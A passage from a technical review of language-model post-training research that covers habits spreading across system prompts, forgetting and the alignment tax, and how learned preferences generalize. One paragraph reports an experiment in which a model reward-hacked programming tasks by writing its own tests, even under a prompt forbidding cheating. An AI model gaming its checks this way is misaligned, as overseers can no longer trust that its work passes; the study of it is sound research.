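Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to how close a training prompt is to the model's default behaviour. To measure this, they averaged the model's internal activations over 10,000 web texts, with and without each system prompt, and compared the averages. Behaviour learned under prompts further from the default tended to spread less. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, averaged over four behaviours.

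The order of training also mattered. The next table gives the percentage of answers that mention a goblin after one or two rounds of training.

| Goblin training | Under the chosen system prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the chosen system prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 |
| Without a system prompt, then with the chosen one | 72.8 | 68.0 |

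The difference between 0.4 and 68.0 per cent overstates the effect of the order, because the first round had already raised the rate under other prompts to 46.4 per cent. The second round added 21.6 points, whereas the same training left the rate at only 0.4 per cent in a model that had not had the first round. This fits OpenAI's loop, because if goblins had entered the SFT data without the Nerdy prompt, the effect of later Nerdy training could have spread more easily to other prompts.

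Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to contain the habit. The usual KL penalty limits change only on training inputs, so they added one for requests without a system prompt:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_\emptyset, x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_0$ is the model before training, and $s_\emptyset$ marks the default setting with no added system prompt. An alternative, replay, mixes the original model's answers in that setting into the training data. These are the goblin rates, in per cent, after training under "You are a helpful assistant":

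| Method | Qwen, training prompt | Qwen, other prompts | Llama, training prompt | Llama, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 56.0 | 39.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Added KL penalty | 61.0 | 4.5 | 64.0 | 6.1 |
| Replay | 62.7 | 4.0 | 64.7 | 5.4 |

Both methods protected settings that they didn't directly cover, but it is less certain that they would have confined a rewarded personality to its training prompt. In a separate experiment with GRPO, a model could cheat on programming tasks by writing its own test. After ordinary training, it cheated on 49.8 per cent of tasks under the training prompt and 53.6 per cent under a prompt that forbade cheating. A similar KL penalty cut the rate to 0.2 per cent or less in every setting, including under the training prompt. This is the desired result for cheating, but a developer who wants a playful style under one prompt might lose it there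 too.

### Tracing style habits in use

The investigation of GPT-5.1 covered goblins only because one researcher had noticed them. Counting words in user traffic is an easy way to track a known habit, but someone first has to choose the words. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that looks for faults without such a list. It uses reasoning models to examine how users respond to a model and identify cases where that model has done something wrong. This method might also miss a single goblin metaphor, since a user who finds it charming has no reason to object.

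Using a construction often isn't always a fault. *Not X, but When* examines whether a model uses its favourite construction where a competent speaker would, and finds that a substantial share of uses don't meet that standard. It also tracks the construction's frequency through the training stages of open models and through public preference data, an analysis outsiders can't do for GPT-5.

The goblin metaphors differ from other verbal habits of language models mainly in being easy to spot. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews research on language models' overuse of words such as "delve" and "meticulous", including work on a Llama model that ties the overuse to learning from human feedback. These words suit many of the sentences they appear in, so someone reading a single answer would have little reason to suspect a habit.

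## Earlier abilities lost in post-training, and what predicts the loss

Training added the habit of using goblin metaphors, but it can also remove abilities that a model had before, such as solving mathematics problems or following formatting instructions. The apparent size of the loss depends partly on how researchers count it.

### Counting a loss

Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, test a model on several benchmarks and average its scores to get its general capability $C$. Forgetting is the fall in this average from the reference model to the tuned model:

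$$F = C(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - C(\pi_\theta)$$

A model might answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after tuning, but lose 80 of the original 600 and gain 80 others. $F$ would then be zero, even though the model has forgotten 8 per cent of all the questions, or 13 per cent of those it used to get right.

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue that remembering one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another, so they compare answers item by item. They measure forgetting as the share of items the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and backward transfer as the share that went from wrong to right. Forgetting minus backward transfer equals the fall in average accuracy.

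Many of their tests are multiple-choice, so some changes come from lucky guesses. They assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of items it gets right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. Corrected forgetting is then

$$F_{\mathrm{true}} = \max\left(F_{\mathrm{item}} - \frac{1-a_{\mathrm{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\mathrm{after}}),\; 0\right)$$

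If each of the 1,000 questions has four options, the model got about 13.3 per cent of them right by luck before tuning. With a later error rate of 40 per cent, it would be expected to get 40 per cent of those lucky answers wrong after tuning, or 5.3 per cent of all the questions, so only 2.7 percentage points of the 8 per cent count as forgetting.

This correction may be too small because it gives a lucky guess the same 40 per cent chance of turning wrong as any other correct answer. A model that guessed the first time will probably guess again, and a guess among four options is wrong 75 per cent of the time. If the model guesses at the same 533 questions both times, it should lose about 100 correct answers and gain about 100 by luck alone, more than the 80 in the example. However, a model with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer every time, which produces fewer changes than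 guessing. Running the unchanged model twice would show how many changes are noise.

### Losses by training stage and ability

Harmon and colleagues compared nearly 30 trained models with their starting versions on 12 public tests. The table gives some of the results, corrected for guessing, as percentages of the items in each group. The culture group contains only two tasks, one about sports and one about film recommendations.

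| Training | Model | Lost, all | Gained, all | Lost, culture | Gained, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 | 10.9 | 3.2 |
| Continued pretraining on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 4.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 | 16.5 | 19.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 |
| Reasoning, from a pretrained model | R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 9.3 | 15.4 | 29.0 | 35.0 |
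| Reasoning, small dataset | s1.1 7B | 7.7 | 9.1 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Reasoning about code | Nemotron Code 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 | 21.8 | 10.4 |
| Reasoning about maths | OpenMath2 8B | 28.8 | 4.2 | 49.9 | 6.9 |

Llama's average score hardly changed in instruction tuning, although about a tenth of its answers went from right to wrong and about a tenth from wrong to right. Harmon and colleagues call most of these losses low to moderate, and smaller than earlier research had led them to expect. Larger models usually lost less. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3B model lost 8.5 per cent of items in instruction tuning and the 32B model lost 6.7 per cent.

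OpenMath2 lost 17.1 per cent of the mathematics items, even though it had been trained on mathematics. It seems unlikely that the model had forgotten so much. Harmon and colleagues read the outputs of models trained on reasoning about code and found answers in the wrong form, so OpenMath2 may have had the same problem.

None of these results isolates the effect of preference tuning. The Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 instruct models went through both SFT and preference tuning, and the study compares only the pretrained model with the finished one. It also groups SFT with reinforcement learning in the reasoning results, because the two showed similar patterns. Its literature table lists a loss of about 2 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, after SFT followed by DPO in a 2024 study by Fernando and colleagues. Yamamoto and Kawahara's separate scores for each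 stage also show only a small average loss from preference tuning.

### The alignment tax

Researchers call the loss of general abilities during preference tuning the alignment tax. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found a pronounced tax on standard language tasks when they trained OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model. Techniques that reduced forgetting often weakened the effect of RLHF as well. The best trade-off came from averaging the weights of the model before and after RLHF:

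$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\mathrm{before}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\mathrm{after}}$$

If RLHF moved a weight from 1.0 to 2.0 and $\alpha$ is 0.3, the averaged weight is 1.7. Lin and colleagues then improved the method by using different values of $\alpha$ for different layers.

Averaging worked less well in the later mapping study. Harmon and colleagues averaged the weights of three models with those of their starting versions. Only one model improved overall, and the gain was small. Another repeated words and usually gave no final answer. They suspect that these models' weights had moved further apart than in earlier research. If so, averaging may suit a light preference stage better than long training on reasoning.

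Preference tuning can also improve abilities. *Insights into Alignment* (Saeidi, Verma and colleagues, 2025) tested DPO and its variants on 13 benchmarks. The methods improved mathematical problem-solving but helped little with complex reasoning. Using an instruction-tuned model improved truthfulness.

### Preference pairs that cause less loss

Kim and colleagues looked in the preference data for the cause of forgetting. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of human comparisons, using either about 43,000 helpfulness pairs or a similar number of harmlessness pairs. They measured forgetting on MMLU, IFEval, HumanEval, GSM8K and a set of school science questions.

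Training on all the helpfulness pairs lowered Llama's average score from 76.86 to 71.51, a drop ($F$) of 5.35 points. Instruction following (IFEval) fell by 9.9 points and math problem solving (GSM8K) by 8.6, but factual knowledge (MMLU) fell by only 2.6.

The proposed remedy, BALIGN, gives every pair a risk score based on three features:

- The reference margin is the difference between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token under the starting model. A large margin is risky in either direction. If the model already strongly favours the chosen answer, the pair teaches little but still moves the weights. If it strongly favours the rejected one, reversing that preference takes a large change.
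- The length difference matters because length can outweigh quality in the DPO loss.
- The vocabulary overlap compares the words of a pair with those of the general tests. Kim and colleagues expect pairs with unfamiliar vocabulary to teach preferences with less interference.

To test each feature, they sorted the helpfulness and harmlessness data by that feature into five equal groups and trained a separate Llama model on each group. Forgetting ($F$) rose from 0.08 for the group with the safest reference margins to 3.48 for the riskiest. Most of this rise came between the two riskiest groups, from 0.84 to 3.48, so the most extreme pairs caused most of the forgetting. For length difference, $F$ rose less steadily, from 0.38 to 2.19. Vocabulary overlap did not predict forgetting, but the model trained on the group with the most overlap learned preferences less well.

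BALIGN then keeps the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest combined risk. Each cell of the next table gives forgetting first, then the gain in preference accuracy, both in points.

| Training pairs | Llama, helpfulness | Llama, harmlessness | Qwen, helpfulness | Qwen, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.35 / 3.76 | 5.42 / 8.67 | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.49 / 8.06 |
| Random 5 per cent | 2.09 / 3.16 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.70 / 3.46 |
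| BALIGN's 5 per cent | 0.86 / 4.61 | 0.93 / 10.82 | 0.38 / 3.39 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Most of the reduction in forgetting came from using less data. Averaged over the four settings, forgetting fell from 3.64 points with all the pairs to 1.25 with a random 5 per cent and 0.58 with BALIGN. BALIGN's selection of pairs made a larger difference to preference learning, particularly for Qwen on harmlessness, where the gain was 8.37 points instead of 3.46.

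Some of the differences in forgetting are tiny. For Llama on harmlessness, BALIGN's general score, an average of five tests, was 0.15 points above the random subset's. Solving one more of HumanEval's 164 problems would raise that average by 0.12 points.

Preference accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the model gives the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, so it doesn't measure the quality of what the model writes. The five general tests also leave out refusals, so they can't show whether the selected pairs protect safe behaviour.

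### Distance from the starting model

Kim and colleagues aim to limit changes to the model's weights. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that forgetting depends instead on how far the probabilities of the model's answers move. They compared SFT with online reinforcement learning on three language tasks and one robot task:

- mathematics questions
- chemistry questions
- using software tools
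- picking up a can with a simulated robot arm

For the language tasks, Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their reinforcement learning used GRPO with a reward only for success and no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o supplied the worked solutions. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval.

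A model can appear to forget little because it has learned little of the new task. To account for this, one study compared the best trade-offs between new-task performance and old scores that each method achieved across dozens of models trained with different settings. With reinforcement learning, the old scores hardly changed as the new task improved. With supervised fine-tuning (SFT), progress on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics. Using a larger model did not remove SFT's trade-off in chemistry, which was the same at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

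They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whichever method caused it. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the tuned model $\pi$, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{new task}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)\big]$$

This rule is convenient because a developer can calculate the divergence without any data from old tasks.

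Most of the evidence comes from a small network that Shenfeld and colleagues could train hundreds of times. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothes and to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, where any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even digit. They then trained it further on the digits alone and tested how well it still recognised clothes.

Many models can solve the digit task. Suppose the starting model, shown an image of a 4, gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.16 and each odd digit 0.04. One tuned model gives 0.198 to each even digit and 0.002 to each odd one. Another gives 0.982 to the digit 0 and 0.002 to each of the others. Both are correct 99 per cent of the time, but the KL divergence is about 0.43 for the first and 3.11 for the second. If the rule holds, the second model should forget more about clothes.

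In this setting, a curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting ($R^2$ = 0.96). Measures of weight change had $R^2$ values of 0.34 to 0.58. In the language models, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute this weaker fit to noise in their estimates, but the remaining 29 per cent of the variation could also reflect other causes of forgetting.

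Two more experiments with the small network support the rule. Shenfeld and colleagues identified the correct labels that would keep the network closest to its starting point, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning also matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that the answers a model learns to give affect forgetting more than the training algorithm does.

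### Why online training stays close

Online training might forget less because the model writes the answers itself, or because many online methods, unlike SFT, also learn from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these two factors on the chemistry task. GRPO trains online on both correct and incorrect answers, and a simpler online method, 1–0 Reinforce, trains only on the correct ones. SFT is the offline method with correct answers only. For an offline method with both, they used SimPO, with this loss:

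$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - 1\big)$$

Models trained with either online method forgot similarly small amounts, while those trained with SimPO forgot about as much as those trained with SFT. Training on the model's own answers therefore did more to limit forgetting than learning from wrong answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues' SimPO result is only indirect evidence about DPO. Both are preference methods, but SimPO has no reference model to limit how far training moves the model, and the pairs contrasted correct chemistry answers with incorrect ones from another model. Shenfeld and colleagues also did not test offline training on pairs written by the model itself, so we can't tell whether those would reduce forgetting as much as answers generated during training do.

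Their explanation begins with a model that samples answers and keeps only the correct ones. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0(S)$ the total probability that the starting model gives them. For any distribution $q$ that gives only correct answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, \pi_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_0(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such $q$. The first term is zero only when $q$ keeps the correct answers in their original proportions, as discarding the wrong answers does. Discarding them is therefore the smallest possible change that achieves perfect accuracy.

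Suppose the starting model is correct in a quarter of its attempts. If training removes the incorrect answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones, the divergence from the starting model is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If SFT instead teaches the model to always give one particular correct solution, and the starting model gave that solution a log-probability of −100, the divergence is 100, although accuracy is just as high.

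Online training repeats this step in small updates, so it tends to find a solution close to the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it reaches the closest one when success is all or nothing and the set of possible models has a suitable mathematical form, which neural networks don't generally have. The proof also uses KL divergence from the tuned model to the starting one, whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL divergence from the starting model to the tuned one. This difference hardly matters in the small network, where the two measures predicted forgetting with $R^2$ values of 0.93 and 0.96, respectively.

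### Later tests of the rule

*Retaining by Doing* (2025), by other researchers, also found an advantage for online training, but a weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. GRPO diverged less from the starting model and forgot less than several forms of SFT. But across the paper's models, methods and datasets, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27 per cent of the variation. In some comparisons, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. The estimates used only 100 examples each, which may have weakened the correlation.

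*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same Qwen model and a similar science task. It examined circuits, which are groups of internal components that work together on a task. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits but learned the new task more slowly. The study suggests that preserving circuits may help explain the difference in forgetting, since KL divergence in the outputs doesn't fully predict it.

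*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) challenges earlier comparisons of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning. Those comparisons often used old datasets, which a model may have seen in pretraining and could therefore retain more easily. Luo, Wang and colleagues instead trained vision-language models on a sequence of recent tasks, including navigation, medical questions and financial charts. Both SFT and reinforcement learning caused catastrophic forgetting. The KL penalty usually used in GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, didn't prevent it and made the new tasks harder to learn.

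Luo and colleagues attribute this to measuring the divergence on the wrong prompts. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses prompts from the old task:

$$\text{change in old-task reward} \le B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

$B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum answer length in tokens and $\bar{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per token on old prompts. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, a maximum length of 100 tokens and a divergence of 0.0002, accuracy can't fall by more than 10 points. If the maximum length is 1,000 tokens instead, the limit rises to about 32 points.

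Divergence on new prompts gives no such guarantee unless the new and old tasks are similar. This may explain why it predicted forgetting so well in the small network but less reliably elsewhere.

Luo and colleagues propose limiting how much the weights that moved most during earlier tasks can change in later training. They report that this method reduces forgetting, and it needs no old data. Their results are compatible with those of Shenfeld and colleagues if online training usually causes less forgetting than SFT but can still cause a lot. PPO's loss on Reddit summaries, described earlier, is another reason not to assume that online training is safe.

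### Erased or no longer triggered

A fine-tuned model that fails a test it used to pass may still have the ability being tested. In 2024, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model infers from the prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new task. A model tuned on legal memos might then treat a request for a program as a request for a memo about programming. The researchers found that a different prompt could bring the ability back, as their explanation predicts.

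Harmon and colleagues saw a similar effect in models trained further on code. The models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they answered questions in an ordinary chat format, but the measured loss was much smaller when the prompt included a few example questions and answers.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, define spurious forgetting as a drop in performance without a corresponding loss of knowledge. They argue that the first steps of training on a new task disrupt the link between the model's knowledge and the old task. Brief training on a few examples from the old task could restore performance, and freezing the network's lower layers reduced the damage in four settings. *Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that this link mainly affects the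 first few tokens of an answer, so retraining only the output layers may be enough.

A model that regains a lost ability after retraining may simply have learned the material again. A good test is to retrain it on some of the forgotten facts and ask about the others. If it can answer those too, it must still have had them stored.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then only on biographies of new people. When the new facts overlapped with B but not A, the model's recall of A collapsed, partly recovered and then slowly declined. The model was not trained on A during this time, so it must have retained the facts it could later recall again. When the new facts overlapped with both sets, recall of both fell slowly and steadily.

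Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a simplified model. If facts share some structure, learning new ones moves the hidden embedding $h_a$ of every old fact in the same direction:

$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ measures how much structure the facts share, and $\bar{\delta}$ is the average error signal from the new facts. The shift favours the kinds of answers found in the new data but mostly preserves the old facts' positions relative to one another.

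Suppose the correct hometown of a person in set A is Lyon. The model gives Lyon a score of 5, Nantes 3 and Oslo 1, and Oslo is among the answers in the new data. A common shift that adds 6 to Oslo's score makes the model answer "Oslo". Lyon still scores higher than Nantes, so removing the shift restores the right answer.

The recovery depends on normalisation, a step that rescales each embedding to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less room for the information specific to each fact. This helps at first because the model's specific guesses about the new people are wrong. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift interferes with them, so training reverses it. However, smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

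Palit and colleagues also prevented the collapse in the small model by subtracting the common shift, and restored old facts in a pretrained language model by removing one direction from each weight update. So when a model fails a single test of a fact, the fact may be hidden at that point in training rather than erased. The experiments covered factual recall and next-token training, so they don't show that abilities lost in preference tuning are hidden in the same way.

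Some changes affect a model's internal representations as well as its answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues compared how their models represented random Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the training tasks. On a similarity scale where 1 means no change, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although both did about equally well on the new task.

### What a lost ability looks like

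A model that stops following instructions may still include the right answer in its output. A model trained on code may answer a question about an American president and then continue with a program, or put the answer inside one. Harmon and colleagues also found models that gave a number when they were supposed to give the letter beside it. A program that checks only for the letter marks such an answer wrong, so researchers should read a sample of failures before they conclude that a model has lost the knowledge.

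More severe damage is easy to see. For example, one mathematics model in the mapping study sometimes produced random text in several languages. A less strict marking program might give the model a higher accuracy score, but that would not help a user who receives such an answer.

Hidden and eroded facts both produce fluent, confident mistakes, so a user who didn't already know the answer would have no reason to doubt the model's. During the collapse in Palit and colleagues' experiment, the model's wrong answers about people it had learned about earlier tended to be the most common answers in the new biographies. If a model gives the same few towns for many unrelated people, a shift shared across facts is a likely cause, and a different prompt or further training may help. When facts erode, each drifts towards the answers of the new facts it most resembles, so the mistakes are more scattered.

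## Learned preferences that fail on new data, and training objectives that allow for it

A model can keep all its earlier abilities and still answer new inputs badly, because the preference it learned doesn't carry over to them. Researchers can test for this without generating any text, by checking how often the model ranks pairs of answers the same way people did.

### Implicit and explicit reward models

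DPO's implicit reward and the separate, explicit reward model of classic RLHF can learn from the same comparisons. An explicit reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open which generalises better, the implicit reward or the explicit model.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or Arena, a set of conversations from the Chatbot Arena site. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on pairs from five other datasets. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the three models, where guessing would score 50.

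| Training data | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 79.0 | 77.7 | 62.0 | 64.0 |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3 | 71.6 | 63.1 | 66.8 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8 | 80.5 | 65.4 | 67.9 |

On familiar data, the explicit and implicit rewards were equally accurate, at about 77 per cent overall. On the other datasets, the explicit reward averaged 66.3 per cent and the implicit reward 63.5 per cent, and the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90 per cent of the individual comparisons. Both fell by far more than the roughly 3 points between them, and the implicit reward lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

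Some of that loss could come from harder test sets, but accuracy also fell when the test set was fixed and only the training data changed. Gemma-2B with an explicit reward ranked 70.4 per cent of HH-RLHF pairs correctly after training on HH-RLHF, 58.0 per cent after training on UltraFeedback and 54.2 per cent after training on Arena. The last figure is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

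Lin and colleagues also tested the move from Reddit posts to news, using some news summaries that the same annotators had compared. The implicit reward again did worse than the explicit one. But after training on Arena, Gemma-2B's implicit reward was about a point better than the explicit one on two of the other datasets, and it also did better on RewardBench, a collection of harder tests.

The difference between explicit and implicit rewards can matter when a reward model supplies new training data. In iterative DPO, the model writes several answers to each new prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The only model tested, the small Gemma-2B, won 10.09 per cent of length-adjusted comparisons with GPT-4 after its initial DPO training. Two further rounds raised this to 13.86 per cent with the explicit reward and 11.13 per cent with the implicit one.

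### Reward models trained on a weaker model's labels

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested newer models using weak-to-strong training. A small model learns from the original preference labels in half of a dataset. It then labels the other half, and a larger model learns from those labels. This setup imitates a future in which people have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

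The next table gives the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic Helpful is the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF.

| Model | Labels | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | Original | 74.03 | 52.96 | 63.89 |
| Llama 8B | From the 1B model | 75.74 | 54.42 | 68.69 |
| Llama 8B | Original | 79.34 | 60.98 | 73.50 |
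| Llama 8B with anchoring | From the 1B model | 77.60 | 61.15 | 71.82 |

The larger model beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but was hardly better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. An 8B model trained on Anthropic Helpful scored 72.64 on that dataset, 18.2 points higher. Training on the original HelpSteer3 labels still leaves a gap of 11.7 points, and the weaker labels account for the other 6.6. Across all 24 transfers in the study, the average gap was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 came from the change of dataset and 1.15 from the weaker labels. Better labels on the source data would therefore close only a small part of the average gap.

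Besides subject, these datasets differ in answer length and annotation rules. The preferred answers average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues don't separate the effects of these differences. The direction of transfer also matters. A Llama student trained on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs scored 92.7 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, another safety dataset, slightly above the 90.8 per cent of a student trained on that dataset. The PKU-trained student scored only 64.2 per cent on Anthropic's pairs, compared with 73.1 per cent for a student trained on them.

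Their remedy, representation anchoring, adds a penalty when the hidden embeddings of an answer's tokens move away from those of a frozen copy of the starting model. It raised the Anthropic Helpful score in the table by almost 7 points and increased training time by about 14 per cent. The strongest penalty they tried did worse than the weakest, so some movement is useful. Anchoring failed in one transfer, where a Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.82 on Anthropic Helpful, below its smaller teacher's 59.43.

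In a test closer to practical use, the Llama reward models picked the best of four UltraFeedback answers. Anchoring raised their accuracy by an average of 2.2 points. The reward model trained on HelpSteer3 still picked the best answer only 48.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.5 per cent for the one trained on UltraFeedback.

### Training for the worst mixture

Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss over the training pairs, which amounts to assuming that future inputs will have the same mixture. Distributionally robust training instead minimises the worst average loss over every distribution within a set distance of the training data:

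$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P:\ D(P,\hat P)\le \rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a training pair, $\ell$ its DPO loss, $\hat P$ the training distribution, $D$ a measure of distance between distributions and $\rho$ the radius. The model is trained to minimise its expected loss on the distribution within that radius where the loss is highest.

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied this idea with two distances. With KL divergence, the worst distribution has a simple form, which gives KLDPO:

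$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KLDPO}} = \sum_i w_i\,\ell_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i - \bar\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

$\bar\ell$ is the average loss. Pairs with a high loss get more weight. A lower temperature $\tau$ strengthens this reweighting, which corresponds to a larger radius.

Suppose that a dataset has 90 pairs of forum summaries with a loss of 0.3 each and 10 pairs of news summaries with a loss of 0.9 each. The reweighting has this effect:

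| $\tau$ | Weight on news (%) | Weighted loss | KL divergence from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 27 | 0.46 | 0.11 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 0.63 | 0.63 |

At $\tau = 0.5$, each news pair counts 3.3 times as much as a forum pair. As the model improves on news, the two losses move closer together and the extra weight shrinks. But a mislabelled forum pair would also have a high loss, so KLDPO would give it more weight even though its label is wrong.

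The other version, WDPO, uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to travel to turn one distribution into another. The opponent can then move examples to nearby points instead of only reweighting them. Solving this exactly is impractical, so Xu and colleagues approximate it with a penalty on the loss's sensitivity to small changes in the training examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big\lVert \nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big\rVert^2}$$

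They also prove, for a simplified class of models, that the estimated weights approach their ideal values as the data grows. Halving the error bound takes 4 times as much data for DPO and 16 times as much for the robust versions. Whether a better bound exists for the robust versions is an open question.

### Tests of WDPO and KLDPO

Xu and colleagues tested three kinds of shift, the simplest of which was a new mixture of known preferences. They trained GPT-2 on preferences that combined a fear score and an anger score, with most of the weight on fear, then tested it with the weight moved towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and became much worse further away, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed fairly stable.

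They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on pairs of qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity, scored by the reward model ArmoRM. They tested it on five scores, three of which were absent from training. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five. The new scores came from the same reward model, and qualities such as truthfulness and honesty overlap, so this shift is also fairly mild.

The third experiment used general tests of ability. The table shows selected scores, in per cent, for models trained on ArmoRM's overall preferences. MuSR tests multi-step reasoning.

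| Model and method | IFEval | MATH | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 |
| Llama 3B, WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 |
| Llama 3B, KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 |
| Llama 8B, DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 |
| Llama 8B, KLDPO ($\tau = 0.01$) | 75 | 22 | 36 |

These tasks are further from the training data, but the starting models could already do many of them. The comparison doesn't include scores from before preference tuning, so KLDPO may have preserved abilities that DPO damaged, rather than carried a preference into a new domain. One 8B model solved only 3 per cent of the mathematics problems, which suggests that tuning damaged it.

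### Separate allowances for groups, prompts and preferences

Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, divide the shift into three parts. The mixture of groups can change, the prompts within a group can change, and people can prefer a different answer to the same prompt. TPO gives each part its own radius:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega:\ \frac12\lVert\omega-\alpha\rVert_1\le\rho^{\omega}}\ \sum_g \omega_g\,R_g(\theta)$$

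Here $\alpha_g$ is group $g$'s share of the training data, $\omega_g$ is its new weight, and $R_g$ is its worst loss after changes within the group. In the forum and news example, a radius of 0.1 would let the weight on news rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

To calculate $R_g$, TPO searches for a small change to the embedding of each prompt that raises the loss. It also allows for a fraction $\rho^S$ of the preference labels being reversed. If $m$ is the DPO margin, reversing a label changes the loss from $-\log\sigma(m)$ to $-\log\sigma(-m)$, which is larger by exactly $m$. The worst-case loss is therefore

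$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho^S\max(m,0)$$

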